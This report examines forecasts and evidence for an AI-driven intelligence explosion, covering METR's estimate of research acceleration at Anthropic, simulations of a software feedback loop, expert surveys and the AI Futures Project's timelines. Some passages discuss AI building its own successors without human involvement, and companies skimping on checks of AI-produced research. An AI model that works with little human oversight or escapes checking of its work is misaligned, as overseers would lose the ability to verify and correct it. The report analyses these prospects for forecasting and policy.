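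The baseline is also open to question, because METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Progress has also accelerated by a factor of about 1.9 before, when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A new training method can speed up progress for a year or two until its easy gains run out.

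### Whether the money explains it

The most common reply to METR was that Anthropic's spending on compute had grown even faster than its progress. Part of this reply doesn't explain the acceleration. If a company has always tripled its training compute every year, continuing to do so explains why its models keep improving but not why they have begun to improve faster. To cause that, training compute would have to grow at an increasing rate, and METR says it is confident that this was not the cause.

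If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, METR's result implies an even larger speed-up in algorithmic progress. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Each 2.7-fold increase in either adds 6.5 ECI points, so compute adds about 10 points a year and algorithms about 7. If the total rises 1.9-fold, from 17 points a year to 32, and compute still adds 10, algorithms must add 22. They would have to improve about three times as fast as before, with efficiency growing about 30-fold a year instead of threefold.

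This rough calculation treats Anthropic as a typical company and counts every improvement that doesn't come from more compute, including better data, as algorithmic. The result is high enough to suggest that either something remarkable is happening or the index overstates the change. Companies train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, so an index made up of such tasks could rise faster than the models' ability to do other work.

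The sceptics' reply has more force for the compute used by experiments and AI agents, because that part of the budget can grow very quickly, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase for AI coding suggests. If r is 1 and total research input grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, efficiency will eventually grow twice as fast (in doublings per year), even though the feedback loop is no stronger. AI would be doing a large part of the extra work, as METR believes, but the company would need ever more chips for it, and the acceleration would stop when the budget stopped growing.

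Dean Ball, the OpenAI employee who distinguished weak from strong recursion in *Iron Makes Iron*, objected that, regardless of the numbers, Anthropic's staff describe an assistant, which is weak recursion. Ball is right that the report does not show strong recursion, with AI in control and little human oversight. But the human role fades by degrees, and METR expects autonomous contributions to grow. A company that relies on AI for most of its speed would also give up a lot by slowing down to check the work.

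METR's findings weaken one part of the case against self-sustaining acceleration. If progress has sped up as much as METR estimates, either research input has grown enormously or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than an r of 1 implies. METR reports no strongly diminishing returns, which favours the second explanation. If r is nearer 2 than 1, even last spring's fourfold gain would have been enough to pass the test, provided that research as a whole had gained as much as the engineers said they had.

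Companies could reduce this uncertainty without publishing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to release figures on how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. Economists could use the first two to calculate r for a leading company instead of assuming it. These figures still wouldn't show how a model's capability affects research. A company could measure that by randomly assigning last month's model to some teams and this month's to others, then comparing how much they got done.

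## Forecasts of how fast and how large an explosion would be

Without such figures, forecasters have to guess at r and much else. Many measure speed in years of progress at the earlier pace. If AI improves as much in one year as it used to in four, that year counts as four years of progress. The size of an explosion also depends on how long the fast period lasts. At four times the earlier pace, AI would make 16 months of progress in four months and 40 years of progress in ten years.

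### A simulation of the software loop

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated an explosion to estimate its speed and size. The simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each working 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the company's compute stays constant and only its software improves.

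They assume that effective compute (training compute times the quality of the algorithms) had been growing about tenfold a year, and that half of this progress came from software. Three other inputs are uncertain:

| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
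| Distance to the best possible software, in years of progress at the earlier pace | 6 to 16 | 11 |

Each run draws a random value for every input and follows the loop until the software nears its limit, where r falls and progress slows. It draws the first two inputs on a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 8 is as likely as one between 8 and 32. Davidson and Houlden concluded that there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

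A simplified calculation shows how the first two inputs interact. It sets λ in Jones's equation at 0.5 and leaves out the limit on software. The entries are the years of earlier progress that the first year after automation would bring:

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 8 times | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4 | 7.6 | No limit |
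| 32 times | 1.9 | 6.0 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

If r is 1, an eightfold speed-up produces four years of progress in one year, because software had supplied only half of the earlier progress. This meets the first of Davidson and Houlden's conditions even without any acceleration after the initial jump. Someone who thinks r is at or slightly below 1, and therefore rejects self-sustaining acceleration, could still expect about three years of progress in one.

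If r is 0.4, even a 32-fold jump isn't enough. A high r can make up for a small jump, but it takes longer. With a twofold jump and an r of 2, the first year brings only a year and a half of progress, and then the equation predicts infinite progress within the next nine months.

In the cells marked "no limit", the size of the explosion depends only on the ceiling on software, which is the input with the least evidence. Davidson estimated it by asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a discussion of the paper, he accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation assumes, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. With the current inputs, no run can produce more than 16 years of progress. If the ceiling were equally likely to lie anywhere from 6 to 16 years of progress away, it would stop four runs in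 ten from reaching ten years, whatever the value of r.

### The scientists' warning of September 2026

In their paper, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark, Chan and colleagues also focus on software. They argue that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because the work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and the first company to do it would gain a large advantage. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people several months.

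After full automation, a fall in the price of running AI would let the same budget pay for more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model with a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many researchers after between eight months and two years, though part of the fall in price came from better hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took about seventy years to grow a hundredfold, but the figure usually cited from Bloom and colleagues is 23-fold.

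The paper covers diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow steps such as training. Its evidence is strongest on diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill had estimated r for three branches of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, although two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. Their average λ is 1.40 and their average β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months, and software progress is then more than ten times as fast as today.

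This result lies very close to the point where the equation breaks down, since all later doublings together would take less than two more months. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and assumes no jump when AI takes over the research. With an eightfold jump, which is in the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, progress would pass ten times today's pace in about two weeks.

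In other respects the calculation favors a fast explosion. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to believe when the researchers are copies that tend to have the same ideas. If λ is 0.5 and r stays the same, progress takes 3.7 years to become ten times as fast, and efficiency has to double about 24 times. That is a 17-million-fold improvement, which exceeds the lowest limit in Davidson and Houlden's range, a millionfold improvement.

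Compute matters even more. Ho and Whitfill's own calculation uses the same estimates of r but gives labour a weight of only one third in research, to reflect the compute bottleneck. With that weight, each doubling would take about 46% longer than the last. The first three would take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months, so efficiency would double only twice in the 17 months that otherwise bring nine doublings.

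Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that software alone probably couldn't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. They have no direct evidence on how much the time needed to train models would slow the loop, and the evidence on tasks that resist automation is mostly theoretical. They also warn that estimates of r may be too high, because compute was growing quickly throughout the period the estimates cover. Economists, they add, have tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year.

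The paper concludes only that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, and that the gains from AI have not yet reached the necessary threshold but are probably approaching it. It gives no probability for an explosion. In his Axios report on the paper, Olson writes that self-improving models "will" create an explosion, which is a stronger claim than any in the paper, but he adds that the researchers consider the outcome far from certain.

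They are much firmer about what governments should do. They want companies to report how far they have automated their research, and governments to prepare ways of slowing it and coping with the results. They base this advice on how much is at stake and how little time there would be to react, so it doesn't depend on an explosion being likely.

### What each forecaster was predicting

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. The survey asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

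When the two groups imagined that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which brought the groups closer together. Imagining success on day-long tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

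The superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took rapid progress to mean that AI could do nearly everything people can, while the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit its effects. METR calls the results suggestive at most, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

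According to The Decoder, Clark said in May 2026 that there was about a 30% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. This forecast is about autonomy rather than speed, so although it sounds far bolder, it is compatible with a low answer to METR's question. If such an AI arrived in mid-2028 and progress had kept to its old pace until then, meeting METR's condition would take four and a half years of progress in the last six months of the year.

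The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In its August 2026 update, the group estimated when an automated coder would arrive in three ways: from METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers.

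In the simplest version of the last method, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that AI currently made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to an automated coder. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with the first two guesses, counting from August 2026:

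| Present speed-up of programmers | Excess doubles every 3.5 months | Excess doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 times | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 times | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The dates differ by two years, mainly because nobody knows how much AI helps programmers now. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

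The group also calls the next stage takeoff, but this stage runs from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. It ends roughly where the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence begins. In August the group added the time needed to train each new model, a delay that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasises, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast. One member, Brendan Halstead, also gave a 25% chance that hidden sequential steps would make the stage last at least six months.

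These forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They would not be wrong if governments adopted the limit on the speed of progress that Chan and colleagues suggest. The following probabilities therefore can't be ranked from cautious to bold:

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the METR pilot | Six years of progress in two, before 2029 | 8% |
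| Experts in the same pilot | The same | 20% |
| Clark | AI builds its successor without people, by the end of 2028 | About 60% |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated coder by January 2030, if nothing slows AI down | 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | More than three years of progress in less than one, once AI does all the research | About 60% |
| The same | More than ten years in less than one, on the same condition | About 20% |

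Speedup figures can refer to different kinds of progress. In METR's pilot, "three times as fast" refers to progress from chips and software combined. If each used to supply half of that progress, and chips keep improving at their old rate, software has to improve five times as fast to triple the total. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, "ten times as fast" refers to software alone.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the period used for comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported a 1.9-fold acceleration, which followed an equally large one that Epoch AI had found across the industry after April 2024. Multiplying the two gives a pace 3.6 times that before April 2024, which is above the pilot's threshold. This calculation combines two different indices and treats Anthropic as typical of the industry, and the pace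 would have to last for two years to meet the threshold. Still, someone could describe the same events as only a doubling or as the acceleration that most of the pilot's participants thought unlikely. The pilot's main question also doesn't require AI to have caused the acceleration.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 was wrong, while the latest date Vinge gave, 2030, has not yet passed. More recent forecasters have made predictions detailed enough to check along the way, and they have sometimes overestimated progress and sometimes underestimated it.

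In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. In August 2026 the group estimated that events had moved at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The prediction of coding automation in early 2026 did well, but the predictions that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and about how prominent AI would become in public opinion did badly.

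The scenario also started by overestimating how useful AI was. In an earlier review, the AI Futures Project said that AI was speeding up research in late 2025 by about as much as the project had estimated for the start of that year. It made that estimate before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

The group's forecasts have changed more than the evidence has. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the group's April model had, mainly because of changes to the model rather than new observations. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Another member, Eli Lifland, distrusted the first model, which gave December 2028 for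 a similar milestone, and chose 2030 instead. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

Other forecasts have been too low. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were more capable than its author had expected, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded his raised expectations. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI would be able to speed up research inside AI companies about twofold in early 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic came close to that in October 2026, more than a year early, though AI was probably not the only cause.

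On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz concludes that the METR result is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, before METR's study came out, the AI Futures Project had judged that the world was behind that scenario. Mowshowitz looks only at the speed of AI research, while the group averaged many measures, including revenue and public attention.

All these checks cover the period before research is fully automated, when people still do much of the work. A forecaster who correctly predicted how coding agents would improve could still be wrong about r after full automation, or about where the ceiling lies. No one can test Davidson and Houlden's probabilities until some company's AI does all of its research. METR's question about a threefold acceleration has a fixed deadline, the start of 2029.
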